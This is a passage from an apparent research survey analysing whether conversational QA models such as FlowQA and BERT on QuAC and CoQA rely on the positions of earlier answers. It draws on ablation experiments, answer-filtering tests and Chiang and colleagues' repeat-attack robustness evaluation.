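Chiang and colleagues also trained versions that kept the earlier questions but had no location signal, which allows a rough estimate of how much the gains from location and from the rest of the history overlap. On QuAC, these versions of FlowQA and BERT scored 59.3 and 58.0, which is 5.2 and 2.7 points above their no-history baselines. For FlowQA, location alone adds 8.3 points and the rest of the history alone adds 5.2, but together they add only 10.3. If the gains are additive, about three points are available from either source,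 and these experiments don't show which one the full model uses for them. For BERT, the overlap is only about one point.

On CoQA, FlowQA scored 76.8 without a location signal, practically the same as with one. The rest of the history can therefore supply nearly all of the gain, even though location alone can supply eight points of it. This overlap is so large that the 60% figure for FlowQA is weak evidence about the full model.

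### How the text of an answer reveals its location

Even without the marker, a model can still locate an earlier answer by matching its words to the passage. This should work especially well on QuAC, where answers are long enough that they will rarely occur twice in a passage.

*Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (2023) lists a shortcut of this type among those known for span-selecting models. These models may use words that occur in both the question and the passage as anchors. When a designer prepends earlier answers to the current question, the sentence they came from becomes an anchor. A rule such as "start just after the anchor" can then have the same effect as a rule about the marker.

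The versions that Chiang and colleagues trained on QuAC without a location signal received the earlier questions but not the text of the earlier answers. A model can use those questions to work out roughly where their answers are, and FlowQA's flow layer makes this easier because it keeps a separate memory for each passage word. The 5.2 points that FlowQA gained without the signal may therefore come partly from using location.

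An experimenter can blank out an earlier answer and still show the model its location. But if the passage contains the answer's exact words, supplying those words also reveals the location. Location-only scores are therefore easier to interpret than "text alone" scores.

On CoQA, SDNet seems hardly to match earlier answers in the question to their places in the passage. With those answers prepended to the question but no added marker, it scored 75.7. When Chiang and colleagues blanked out the same answers in the passage, so that the words in the question had nothing to match there, it scored 75.6. CoQA's short answers are poor clues to a position in the passage. A sentence copied from a QuAC passage would be a much better clue, but Chiang and colleagues did not run SDNet on QuAC.

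### Removing inputs from a trained model

To find out what the full models use, Chiang and colleagues trained them normally and changed only the test input. In one test, they blanked out the earlier answers in the passage but kept the markers and the earlier questions. For FlowQA, they also reset the flow layer's memory of the blanked words so that it could not carry their content forward. In the other test, they removed the location signal and kept all the text.

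| Dataset and model | Normal test | Earlier answers blanked | Location signal removed | No-history baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA | 64.4 | 60.5 | 48.1 | 54.1 |
| QuAC, BERT | 63.6 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| CoQA, FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 63.4 |
| CoQA, SDNet | 76.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 68.3 |

FlowQA's results on QuAC fit the positional view well. It lost 3.9 points without the words of the earlier answers and 16.3 without their location. BERT's results fit the view less well, because it lost more without the words (11.0 points) than without the location (8.7). Taken at face value, this means that BERT relies on the words of the earlier answers.

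A standard objection to taking such drops at face value is that the model may fail because the altered input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with pictures in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the input in each picture with a constant value, and the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the first network failed because it had never seen such input.

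BERT's result on QuAC looks similar. BERT scored 62.2 when trained with blanks but 52.6 when the blanks appeared only at test time, even though the second model also had the earlier questions. The remaining input was enough for a score of at least 62.2, so missing information alone cannot explain the additional 9.6-point loss.

Another of Chiang and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. They applied the same blanks to the BERT trained without markers, which receives neither the text of the earlier answers nor their positions in the passage. Its score still fell by 7.9 points, from 58.0 to 50.1. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since the blanks can remove the name that a later "he" refers to, or even part of the next answer. But because this model was never told what the earlier answers were, most of the 11.0 points lost by the full BERT are probably not due to its use of those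 answers as conversation history, which leaves about three points that might be. For FlowQA the same comparison leaves none, because the version without markers lost 4.3 points and the full version lost 3.9.

The method of blanking out words also affects accuracy. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing words with zeros, much as Chiang and colleagues did, was among the more disruptive. On one sentiment dataset, it lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token from BERT's pre-training. Adding inputs with missing words to the training data removed most of the differences between methods.

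Blanks can also bias a model's errors in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that detects a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" once irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. A span selector could similarly become biased towards "no answer", and it would score zero on every answerable question where it gave that response. The average F1 scores can't rule this out for BERT.

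Hase and colleagues nevertheless disagree with part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They hold that if changing the input of a particular trained model makes its predictions worse, the change is unambiguously the cause. They worry instead that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, rather than on what it learned from the data. The results for BERT somewhat support this. Across three training runs, the standard deviation of its score was 0.16 points on normal input, 1.76 with the blanks, and only 0.08 with the location signal removed.

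Removing the markers may affect BERT less because every model was trained on some unmarked passages. No words are marked at the first question of a conversation, although there are no earlier questions at that point either. FlowQA may even process the unmarked passage as if the conversation had just begun and favor answers near the start of the section, where the answers to early questions tend to be. This is a guess, but it would help explain how FlowQA could score six points below a model that was never given any history.

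Comparing the two kinds of experiment splits FlowQA's 16.3-point loss into two parts. Training without the location signal lowers the score by 5.1 points (64.4 − 59.3), which is how much the signal adds beyond what a model can learn without it. The other 11.2 points (59.3 − 48.1) are the gap between FlowQA trained without the signal and FlowQA trained with it, when both are tested on the same kind of input and have the earlier questions and the whole passage available. For BERT, the two parts are 5.6 and 3.1 points.

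Those 11.2 points are the best evidence in these experiments that a model used location in place of reading. The full FlowQA failed to use information from the conversation that another FlowQA did use. It may never have learned to, because the markers already made the training answers easy enough to find, as Lewis and Fan's account of training would predict. Or it may have learned to, but the missing markers disrupted its predictions. On CoQA, FlowQA lost only 0.2 points without the location signal, so there is little to explain.

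## The view that models use earlier answers to rule text out

FlowQA's collapse without its markers shows that it depended on them, but not how it used them. They could have drawn it towards text near the last answer. *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering* (Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci, 2021) suggests that a model could instead use them to filter, which means lowering the score of passage words that have already served as an answer. People rarely need to hear the same answer twice in a row, so words from earlier answers are unlikely to be part of the next one. Filtering can therefore help a model by leaving it fewer places to look, even if it has learned nothing else about the conversation.

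### How often answers repeat in QuAC

On QuAC's validation set, Siblini and colleagues found that 5.7% of answer tokens overlapped with another answer, 74.1% did not, and the remaining 20.2% were the special tokens for "cannot answer". The share of unanswerable questions is also 20.2%, so the count seems to weight every question equally, regardless of answer length. If so, about 7% of the tokens in a real answer (5.7 / 79.8) overlapped with another answer, on average.

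Repetition is rare partly because of what the students ask. In a sample of 100 questions, Choi and colleagues found that 11% were of the "anything else?" type, such as "What else did he research?" Understanding that question involves ruling out the research already mentioned, so excluding earlier answers can be as legitimate a use of context as looking near them. Students also seldom ask the same thing twice. Yatskar classed only 0.7% of QuAC questions as reformulations of an earlier one. Yatskar also found that the answers covered 28.4% of the sentences in a passage, compared with 63.3% in CoQA, so a QuAC teacher nearly always has unused text to draw on.

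Some answers do share words, though. In the conversation about Lorrie Morgan, one answer ends with "leading the group", and the next begins with the same words before going on to the club gigs. Choi and colleagues print another conversation, about the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The student learns that he plagiarised part of a book and, two questions later, asks what he plagiarised. The teacher's answer begins with words already used, "In Geopolitica Pinochet plagiarized", so a model that never reused words from earlier answers could not begin its answer there.

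### Excluding used words by rule

Siblini and colleagues tested how much such cases matter with a hypothetical perfect predictor that always returns one of the human answers. It scores 95.6 F1 rather than 100 because the human answers to a question differ and the scoring script averages over them. They then deleted every word in its predictions that belonged to the previous six answers, but left "cannot answer" unchanged. This strict filter lowered the perfect predictor's score on QuAC by only about three points, to 92.7.

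They next applied the same exclusion to real models, after training. They set the start and end scores of all used words to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. (A span could in principle still start before an earlier answer and end after it.)

| System | Normal F1 | F1 with used words excluded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 95.6 | 92.7 | −2.9 |
| BERT without history | 54.8 | 56.9 | +2.1 |
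| BERT with HAE markers | 63.4 | 62.5 | −0.9 |

A strict rule against reusing words from earlier answers improved plain BERT, even though it blocked correct answers that overlap earlier ones. The rule made BERT with HAE slightly worse, and Siblini and colleagues suggest that this model may already have been filtering out earlier answers. If it rarely reused their words by mistake, the rule would have few mistakes to correct and would mostly block correct answers. This evidence is only indirect, because a better model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including wrongly reusing earlier answers.

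BERT's gain seems too large for filtering to be all the markers do. Learned markers raised its score by 8.6 points, while the rule raised it by 2.1, about a quarter as much. The rule is crude, and a learned filter could make exceptions for conversations like the one about Pinochet. But adding back all 2.9 points that a perfect predictor loses under the rule brings the total to only 5.0, which leaves 3.6 points unexplained.

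A rough calculation suggests why the rule gains so little. According to Qu and colleagues, a validation question has 3.5 earlier turns on average. About a fifth of those will have no answer, which leaves 2.8 answers of about 15 words each, or 42 words in a section of 440. The rule removes about a tenth of the text. It removes much more late in a conversation. Siblini and colleagues note that after six turns, the words already used sometimes make up almost half the passage.

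If markers worked mainly by exclusion, marking more answers should also keep helping, since each one rules out more text. Huang and colleagues report that marking the last answer raised FlowQA's F1 on QuAC by 5.2 points, but marking two answers, or all of them, added only another 0.4. Exclusion could still explain this if the last answer is the one a model is most likely to repeat, because a follow-up question tends to resemble it. HAE also did best with five or six turns marked, which fits exclusion better.

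PosHAE is harder to reconcile with pure filtering, because there is no obvious reason why ruling out an earlier answer should depend on how many turns ago it was given. Yet adding turn numbers raised the score from 63.4 to 64.4 when Siblini and colleagues retrained both models.

### Marking the right answer as already used

The most direct test of filtering is to falsely mark the correct answer as an earlier answer. Siblini and colleagues did this for every question in the validation set, without changing the question or the passage. BERT with HAE fell from 63.4 to 41.7 F1, and BERT with PosHAE, which they call BERT-PHAE, fell from 64.4 to 40.7. They conclude that both models give lower probabilities to words marked as part of an earlier answer.

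However, these models do not filter strictly. A strict filter would score close to zero on any question whose answer carried a false marker, except where another human answer used different words. BERT with HAE scored 41.7 F1. Unanswerable questions can contribute at most 22.7 points, so at least 19.0 must have come from answerable questions, an average of about 25 F1 on each.

The true average is probably higher, because models miss many unanswerable questions. In *Consistency Training by Synthetic Question Generation for Conversational Question Answering*, Hematian Hemati and Beigy (2024) found that a BERT model given earlier questions but no earlier answers recognised 61.9% of unanswerable questions. If BERT with HAE does about as well, with or without the false markers, the markers lowered its average on answerable questions from about 64 to about 36. A false marker makes the model much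 less likely to choose the right answer, but the model can often still choose it if it matches the question well.

The objection about unfamiliar input applies here too. Correct answers seldom carry markers in training, so some of the drop may occur because the model has rarely seen the two together. But the same rarity would also teach a model to rule out marked text, because training should lower the scores of marked words if they are almost never correct.

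An example from Hase and colleagues helps to separate these two possibilities. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask token. The model never saw that token in training for this task, so its response can't reflect anything it learned from the sentiment data. False markers are a milder case because the model saw markers in nearly every conversation, and a small share of them were on words of the correct answer. It therefore had plenty of data to learn what a marker implies about a word.

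So learned filtering probably causes a good part of the drop, though the experiment doesn't measure how much. A useful control would put an extra marker of the same length on unrelated text. If that lowered the score by only a point or two, unfamiliar input could not explain a drop of more than twenty points. The drop was also smaller in models that Siblini and colleagues retrained on the models' own earlier answers, as expected if filtering depends on how reliable the markers are in training.

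A different rule could produce the same drop. If a model has learned to start its answer just after the marked words, a false marker on the correct answer would send it to the following sentence. It would then get the question wrong without having learned to avoid used text in general. Telling the two rules apart requires knowing where the wrong answers fell. If most were right beside the false marker, the model was using the marker to locate its answer, and if they were scattered through the passage, it was only avoiding the marked words. The experiment reports average F1, which is the same in both cases.

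### Avoiding used words while staying nearby

A model can filter out earlier answers and still look near them, because the two work at different scales. In a QuAC section of about 400 words, each of Choi and colleagues' 12 chunks has about 33 words, enough for two average answers of 15 words. The next answer can therefore be in the same chunk as the last one without overlapping it.

A simple scoring rule can include both habits:

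score(i) = c(i) − λ · d(i) − μ · u(i)

Here c(i) is how well candidate i fits the question, d(i) is its distance in chunks from the last answer, and u(i) is 1 if the candidate has already been an answer and 0 otherwise. A positive λ favors candidates near the last answer, and a positive μ penalizes used ones. Siblini and colleagues' exclusion rule amounts to an infinite μ. With μ = 3, the softmax multiplies a used candidate's odds by e^(−3), or about 0.05, but a very good match with the question can still outweigh this penalty.

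Return to the invented violinist. She has won a prize in Rome, the last answer said so, and the student asks, "What else did she win?" With invented scores, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Fit c | Distance d | Used u | Look nearby (λ = 0.5, μ = 0) | Avoid used text (λ = 0, μ = 3) | Both (λ = 0.5, μ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last answer | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | **3.0** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
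| Next sentence, same chunk | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Sentence five chunks away | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.0 | **2.5** | 0.0 |

Suppose a model must choose between the sentence that gave the previous answer, the sentence right after it, and a distant sentence, and the sentence right after it fits the question worst. A model that only favors text near the previous answer chooses the same sentence again. A model that only avoids used text chooses the distant sentence, which is the better fit of the two unused ones. A model that does both chooses the next sentence, despite its poor fit. This combination is the most troubling for anyone who wants the model to read the passage, because each habit is sensible, but together they can outweigh how well a sentence fits the question.

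The experiments so far can be set against what each habit predicts:

| Change | Look nearby | Avoid used text | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude used words from a model with markers | score rises, as it stops repeating the last answer | little change | little change | HAE fell by 0.9 |
| Mark the correct answer as used | score holds or rises | score falls | score falls | HAE fell by 21.7, PosHAE by 23.7 |
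| Mark older answers as well as the last | little gain | gain with each answer | small gain | FlowQA rose by 0.4 |
| Number the answers by turn | score rises | no gain | score rises | PosHAE beat HAE by 1.0 |

The idea that models look near earlier answers doesn't predict the first two results, and the idea that they avoid text already used in answers has trouble explaining the last two. Combining the two ideas fits all four results, but those results come from different models, and a rule with two adjustable weights is easier to fit than a rule with one.

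An example from Chiang and colleagues also supports this view, and suggests that models rule text out by its markers rather than its wording. They inserted a copy of an earlier answer, about the actor Gary Oldman's return to prominence, directly after the original and left the copy unmarked. The student then asked for any other interesting aspects of the article. FlowQA and BERT had both answered this correctly before the change, but afterward both returned the copy. A person avoiding what the student already knew would have skipped the copy, whereas a model that favors unmarked text close to the last answer would return it.

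Chiang and colleagues replaced earlier answers with blanks, which also marked the text to avoid. BERT's 6.9-point gain from location alone may therefore include some filtering. Plain BERT gained 2.1 points from the exclusion rule, which gives a rough estimate of filtering's contribution. If that estimate is about right, most of the 6.9-point gain came from something else, such as favoring text near earlier answers.

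This view might also help explain why FlowQA scored below its no-history baseline when Chiang and colleagues removed its markers. The flow layer would still have steered it towards the part of the passage under discussion, but without markers to identify the words to avoid, it may often have repeated earlier answers. Counting the repeats would show whether it did. To isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter has to lengthen the gap between consecutive answers while keeping the markers on the same words. The change should barely affect the score of a model that only rules out earlier answers, but it should lower the score of one that favours nearby text.

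## What happens when consecutive answers are moved apart

In a test they call the repeat attack, Chiang and colleagues moved consecutive answers apart by inserting copies of passage text between them. They then gave the altered passages to a model trained on ordinary ones. The questions, the correct answers and the words that carry answer markers stayed the same. Since the copies add no new facts, a model that relies on the content of the conversation should score about as well as before, while one that relies on the distance between answers should do worse.

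### How the repeat attack works

On QuAC, where most answers are whole sentences, a script inserts a copy of every answer in the conversation directly after the original. At each question, the markers cover only the original text of the earlier answers, so the unmarked copies look like text that has not yet been an answer.

In their slides, Chiang and colleagues illustrate this with the passage about John Rawls. The student asks about the principles of justice, and the teacher answers, "The first of these is the Liberty Principle". The student then asks what that principle is, and the teacher answers, "establishes equal basic liberties for all citizens". Only the word "which" separates the two answers in the passage. The script inserts a second copy of the first answer before "which" but leaves the markers on the first copy, so nine words now separate the last marked word from the next answer.

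The script also copies the correct answer to the current question, but this can't lower a model's score, because predicting either copy earns the same F1.

Given the usual number and length of QuAC's answers, the attack adds roughly 85 words to a section of 400, or about a fifth.

On CoQA, copying only the short answers would barely widen the gap between consecutive answers, so the script repeats the whole sentence that contains each answer. In one story, the opening sentence introduces a white kitten named Cotton who lives in a barn, and it answers the first two questions, about her colour and her home. After the attack, that sentence appears twice, and the markers stay on the answers in the first copy. The second copy moves the third answer, that Cotton wasn't alone, further from the first two, but it can't separate those two from each other.

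Before the attack, the gap between consecutive answers was most often no more than five words. Afterwards, the distances were much more evenly distributed.

### Results on QuAC

In the Gary Oldman example from the previous section, the copied answer is a 24-word sentence about his role as Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films. The correct answer to the student's next question is the sentence after it, about his part in *Batman Begins*. Adding the copy moves that sentence 24 words further on. FlowQA and BERT both scored 83 F1 with the original passage, but with the copy added, they returned the copy instead of the correct answer and scored 20 and 21.

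Nearly any other fact about Oldman would answer the student's question, so the copy is a bad answer only because it repeats what the student has just heard. Because BERT doesn't receive the earlier answers as separate text, it could detect the repetition only by comparing the copy with the marked words.

The table gives the average scores on QuAC. The last two rows are versions that trained without the location signal.

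| Model | Normal passage | Altered passage | Loss | No-history baseline, normal passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA | 64.4 | 53.3 | 11.1 | 54.1 |
| BERT | 63.6 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 55.3 |
| FlowQA without location | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 | 54.1 |
| BERT without location | 58.0 | 56.5 | 1.5 | 55.3 |

When consecutive answers are moved apart, both full models fall to about the level of a model that never received any conversation history. Knowing the locations of earlier answers helps the models on the original passages, but on the altered ones, FlowQA scores 3.6 points lower with this information than without it, and BERT scores 1.2 points lower.

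The losses on questions that have answers are probably larger than these averages, since the copies should not change how a model handles the unanswerable ones. If scores on the unanswerable questions stay the same, FlowQA loses 14.4 points on the rest and BERT loses 10.7. BERT's loss may be even larger, because Chiang and colleagues found that it often replied "no answer" under attack, which would raise its score on the unanswerable questions.

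They noticed this while reading cases where a good prediction had turned bad. FlowQA more consistently chose the text just after the marked answer, while BERT tended to return something implausible or no answer at all. In a passage about the writer Martin Gardner, one answer is that he regarded research into the paranormal as "tempting God". The student then asks whether he made any related statements, and the correct answer is in the next sentence, about tests of prayer. Both models originally found it, scoring 94 and 100. Under attack, FlowQA returned the copy of the earlier answer, and BERT replied "no answer" and scored zero.

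Chiang and colleagues suggest that BERT has learned to search mainly near the last answer, so it fails when the text there is wrong. That would explain why it gave no answer in the Gardner example, even though the right sentence was only a little further on. But they don't count either kind of error, and they looked only at questions where the score had fallen sharply.

### Which questions lose the most

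The repeat attack makes it possible to compare scores on the same question before and after the answers are moved apart, which the earlier distance plots of Choi and colleagues did not. Chiang and colleagues plotted the scores by the original distance between answers, leaving out the unanswerable questions, and found that the attack lowered scores most where the answers had been close together.

A model that relies on short distances should show this pattern. Adding a copy of 15 words greatly increases the distance from the marker to an answer that started one word after it, but makes little difference if the answer was already 200 words away. However, the models were also less accurate at long distances to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall there.

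The attack also reduces performance twice as much on follow-up questions as on other questions. Chiang and colleagues divided the questions into two groups of about equal size, based on the teacher's advice on whether to follow up.

| Model | Question type | Normal | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA | follow-up | 64.0 | 49.5 | 14.6 |
| FlowQA | other | 64.8 | 57.6 | 7.2 |
| BERT | follow-up | 63.4 | 52.4 | 11.0 |
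| BERT | other | 64.0 | 58.5 | 5.5 |

Before the attack, each model did about equally well on both types of question. Chiang and colleagues had expected follow-up questions to require the most understanding of the conversation, since they are the most likely to depend on the previous turn. But the attack lowered the models' scores on these questions more than on the other type.

These figures also help explain why the attacked models' overall scores fall to the no-history level. If FlowQA without history does equally well on both types of question, as Choi and colleagues' no-history model did, it scores about 54 on each. The attacked FlowQA is then four or five points worse on follow-up questions and three or four points better on the others. BERT shows the same split, with smaller differences. So the attacked models still benefit from the history on some questions, but on follow-ups the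 marker now leads them to the wrong text.

Much of this is consistent with the view that location is legitimate evidence. The last answer's location should matter most for follow-up questions, so even if a model used it sensibly, its performance would drop most on those questions when the location became misleading. But such a model would also use the content of the earlier answer, which was enough to reject the copy in the Oldman passage.

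The two breakdowns overlap, since answers to follow-up questions tend to be near the previous answer, and Chiang and colleagues did not separate the effects of distance and question type. They also broke the losses down by question type only for the models with markers, so it is unclear how much performance on follow-up questions would have dropped without markers.

### Is the unnatural text to blame?

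Ordinary articles don't repeat each important sentence twice in a row. The copies can also break the grammar, because an answer may start or end in the middle of a sentence. A model might therefore do badly on such text for reasons unrelated to the distance between answers.

The versions without location are a good control because they were tested on the same altered passages and lost only 1.5 to 2.4 points. They had less to lose because they started from lower scores, but that can't explain the whole difference. If the attack had removed the 5.1 points that the location signal added to the full FlowQA, plus the 2.4 points that the control lost, FlowQA would have lost 7.5 points. It lost 11.1. The same calculation for BERT gives 7.1 points, but it lost 8.3.

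The control gives a different result on CoQA. Models with and without the location signal all lost between four and five points, so it is hard to attribute the losses there to that signal.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) found in *Same Task, More Tokens* that repetition also lowers the accuracy of newer language models. They gave five models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, each in its own short paragraph, and then lengthened the input by repeating the two paragraphs in turn. Accuracy fell as the input grew, even though the models no longer had to search for the facts. But these inputs grew from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. An increase of a fifth is far smaller, which is consistent with the small losses in Chiang and colleagues' controls.

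### Distance or a tempting copy

A more serious weakness is that the inserted text is itself a plausible answer. In the violinist example from the previous section, the sentence that gave the last answer fits the question best, with a score of 3.0, but a model that only avoids used text rejects it. If we insert an unmarked copy of that sentence, the copy also scores 3.0. The penalty for used text doesn't apply to the copy, so the model chooses it.

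A model that only favours nearby text also gives the copy 3.0, because the copy is in the same chunk as the marker. A model with both habits does too, so the attack can't distinguish between these models.

The control doesn't solve this problem. A model without markers could never exclude the last answer, so the original sentence was already as likely to mislead it as the copy. Inserting the copy only adds another wrong option of the same kind. A model with markers could exclude the original but can't exclude the copy, so it would lose points even if distance had no effect on it.

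The added distance may matter little by itself. An average copy is 15 words long, less than half of one of Choi and colleagues' chunks. With the illustrative penalty of 0.5 per chunk from the previous section, moving the correct answer by 15 words lowers its score by about 0.23, which cuts its odds by only a fifth. Distance alone would cause a large loss only if the penalty were much steeper, so that the model came closer to following a rule such as "start just after the marker".

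Some evidence suggests that avoiding used text isn't the whole explanation. The earlier estimate, based on Siblini and colleagues' experiments, was that excluding used words gains BERT two points, or five at most. Chiang and colleagues' BERT lost 6.8 points more than its control, and FlowQA lost 8.7 more. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a preference for nearby text may also contribute. FlowQA's habit of choosing the next stretch of text fits such a preference too. By a late question, the altered passage contains unmarked copies of several earlier answers, and a model that only avoided markers would have no reason to prefer the copy of the latest one.

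*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes from analyses of this kind that models "rely heavily on short-term distance cues rather than deeper understanding". The repeat attack is better evidence of the lack of understanding than of the reliance on distance cues, because a model that chooses the copy has not detected that it repeats the last answer, whatever led it there.

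The attack's effect also depends on the direction of the conversation. When the next answer comes earlier in the passage than the last one, its copy goes on the side facing the marker. If no other answers lie between them, the copy is the same distance from the marker as the original was before the attack. The model gets full credit for choosing the copy, so the attack hasn't moved the correct answer any farther away. These backward steps could be useful because any extra loss on them must come from the distracting copy or the odd text, not from distance.

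### A cleaner test

To separate the two habits, an experimenter would have to vary the inserted text and its position independently. The table shows four versions and how each habit would affect the score, apart from any small loss the odd text might cause.

| Inserted text | Place | If the model favours nearby text | If the model avoids used text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last answer | between the two answers | falls | falls |
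| Unrelated text | between the two answers | falls | holds |
| Copy of the last answer | far from both answers | holds | falls |
| Unrelated text | far from both answers | holds | holds |

The first row is the repeat attack. The last row shows how much the extra length and unrelated text lower performance by themselves, so any further drop in the second row would be due to distance. The unrelated text should also vary in length, since a preference that fades gradually over the passage would be hard to detect with 15 words but should be clear with 150.

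No published study seems to have run all four versions on QuAC. Doing so would not take much work, because Chiang and colleagues have released their altered files and the scripts that produced them. Researchers have used parts of this design to test language models on other tasks.

*MT-Eval* (2024), a test of how language models handle long conversations, comes closest to comparing the second row with the fourth. The researchers inserted unrelated exchanges from a public collection of chats either at the start of a conversation or between a document and the requests about it. At the start, the exchanges had mixed effects, and two models improved. Between the document and the requests, they lowered the scores of every model except GPT-4, whose score hardly changed. The same kind of material did more harm when it separated two things that belonged together. However, the test did not examine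 the separation of two answers within one passage, which is the question for QuAC.

Levy and colleagues also varied where they put the padding. For most models, accuracy was higher when the two key paragraphs were adjacent than when other text separated them. Book excerpts lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from the same task did for most models, although Levy and colleagues had expected the excerpts to be easier to ignore. Unrelated text can therefore lower accuracy by itself, and a test on QuAC would need the version in the fourth row to measure this effect.

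*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) adopts their method but rejects padding with duplicates, because duplicates put the same information in several positions, which undermines any analysis of position. The same objection applies to the repeat attack, which puts the last answer and the correct answer in two places each.

Two other studies tested the effect of moving relevant pieces of text apart. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) reports that performance on a code-completion task fluctuated by 20 to 30% as the pieces went from adjacent to evenly spread. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) used questions that require several documents. Scores generally fell as the distance between those documents grew, but less so for models with further training on the task. Sensitivity to distance is thus common in models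 that have no answer markers, and some of it probably reflects the difficulty of combining distant facts. A test on QuAC would again need control models that aren't given the locations of earlier answers.

Researchers can also use the variation in real conversations instead of inserting text. *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* (2022) does this for systems that retrieve a passage for each question. It compares a retriever that uses the conversation history with a system based on rewritten questions. The retriever's advantage came largely from turns that stayed on the same topic, and it did worse on first questions and changes of topic. The text is natural, but the comparison again involves different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

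Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, altered the training data instead. They used standalone questions from SQuAD and measured how far each answer was from the nearest passage word that also appeared in the question. They trained one BERT model only on examples where that word came before the answer. On test questions where the word came immediately before the answer, this model scored 88.4 F1, close to the 90.3 of a model trained on the full training set. On questions where the word came immediately after the answer, the first model scored 71.6 and the fully trained model scored 92.5.

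An equivalent experiment on QuAC would train a model only on questions whose answers closely follow the previous answer, then test it on answers elsewhere in the passage. This would show how readily a model learns a rule about distance, but not how much it learns such a rule from ordinary training on QuAC. Shinoda and colleagues' results with their full training set offer a hint. Most answers in that set lie close to a word from the question, and even the model trained on all of it scored about eight points lower when the nearest such word was three or more words away.

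## Where the dependence comes from and how training can weaken it

Much of the dependence must come from the data, because FlowQA behaves so differently on QuAC and CoQA. Removing its answer markers drops it below its no-history baseline on QuAC, but Chiang and colleagues found that doing so on CoQA lowers the score only from 76.9 F1 to 76.7. The repeat attack lowered the CoQA score to 72.0, but it had almost the same effect on a FlowQA trained without the location signal (76.8 to 72.4). The losses on CoQA were also about equal at every original distance between answers, whereas on QuAC they were largest where the answers had been close together. The dependence on CoQA isn't zero, though, since SDNet lost 2.7 points there without its added position feature.

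### Short answers in CoQA

Chiang and colleagues' main explanation for CoQA is that its answers are short. If the next answer lies within 30 words of the last one, that stretch has room for about two average-length answers on QuAC, which leaves a model few options, but eleven on CoQA. The last answer's position still helps on CoQA, but the model needs the question to pick out the right words.

They also argue that a model can often find a CoQA answer using only the sentence that contains it. For example, in the story about the kitten Cotton, "Did she live alone?" needs only the sentence saying that Cotton wasn't alone. To test this, they shuffled the sentences of each CoQA passage and evaluated models that had been trained on normal passages without the location signal. FlowQA fell from 76.8 to 71.7 and SDNet from 75.7 to 70.1, so both kept more than 90% of their scores without the story's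 original order.

This is good evidence that one sentence is usually enough to answer a CoQA question, in which case a model benefits less from knowing where the last answer was. It is weaker evidence that short answers are the reason, because Chiang and colleagues did not shuffle QuAC's passages for comparison or vary answer length alone. CoQA's questioners could also see the passage, which may have made their questions specific enough to identify a sentence however long the answer was. Comparing short and long answers within QuAC would help to separate these explanations.

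### Questions and pay in QuAC

Chiang and colleagues also suggest why QuAC encourages models to use location, but they did not test their suggestions. One concerns the "anything else?" questions, which made up 11% of the sample that Choi and colleagues labelled. Articles tend to keep similar facts together, so the answer to such a question will often be the sentence after the previous answer.

These questions are probably too few to explain the whole dependence. If FlowQA normally scores about 64 on them and the repeat attack reduced that to zero, they would account for 7 of the 11.1 points it lost on QuAC. With a sample of only 100, the true share of such questions could be nearly twice as large, but the attack is also unlikely to reduce the score on them to zero.

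Pronouns may also contribute to the dependence, because a model often doesn't need to work out what they refer to. QuAC's articles are mostly about people, and Chiang and colleagues found that the personal pronouns in a conversation often refer to just one person, usually the subject of the article. A model can then ignore "he" or "she" in a question, so these pronouns don't test whether it can follow the conversation. In Choi and colleagues' sample, references to the article's subject (61%) were also more common than references to something in the conversation (44%). When a pronoun refers to something in the last answer, the next sentence of the article is often still about it, so a model can look nearby without working out the reference.

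The way Choi and colleagues paid their workers may also have contributed. They paid for each completed turn, an average of 33 cents per question, and raised the rate as a conversation got longer. They discarded conversations with fewer than three question-answer pairs, and ended a conversation at the third unanswerable question. Chiang and colleagues think this led students to ask safe questions, which shortened the distance between answers. Choi and colleagues noticed that students whose questions went unanswered often fell back on asking for anything interesting. But a fifth of QuAC's questions have no answer, so the students can't have been very cautious. Answers also lie close together in CoQA, which has few unanswerable questions and was collected differently. Collecting some conversations at a flat rate would show how much the pay mattered.

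### How training turns a pattern into a habit

A pattern in the data is harmful only if training makes a model depend on it. Experiments with standalone questions show how easily this happens, because researchers can choose where the training answers appear.

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 37.5 F1 on the normal development set, compared with 85.1 for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. The first model scored 85.8 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest.

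The first of those two scores shows that BERT was still using the text. The answer's position in the training data identified the right sentence but not the words within it, so BERT had to learn to match the question with the text. However, it learned to do this only for sentences in that position. QuAC's location cue also narrows the search without determining the answer, and Ko and colleagues' result shows that such a cue can still leave a model unable to use the rest of the passage.

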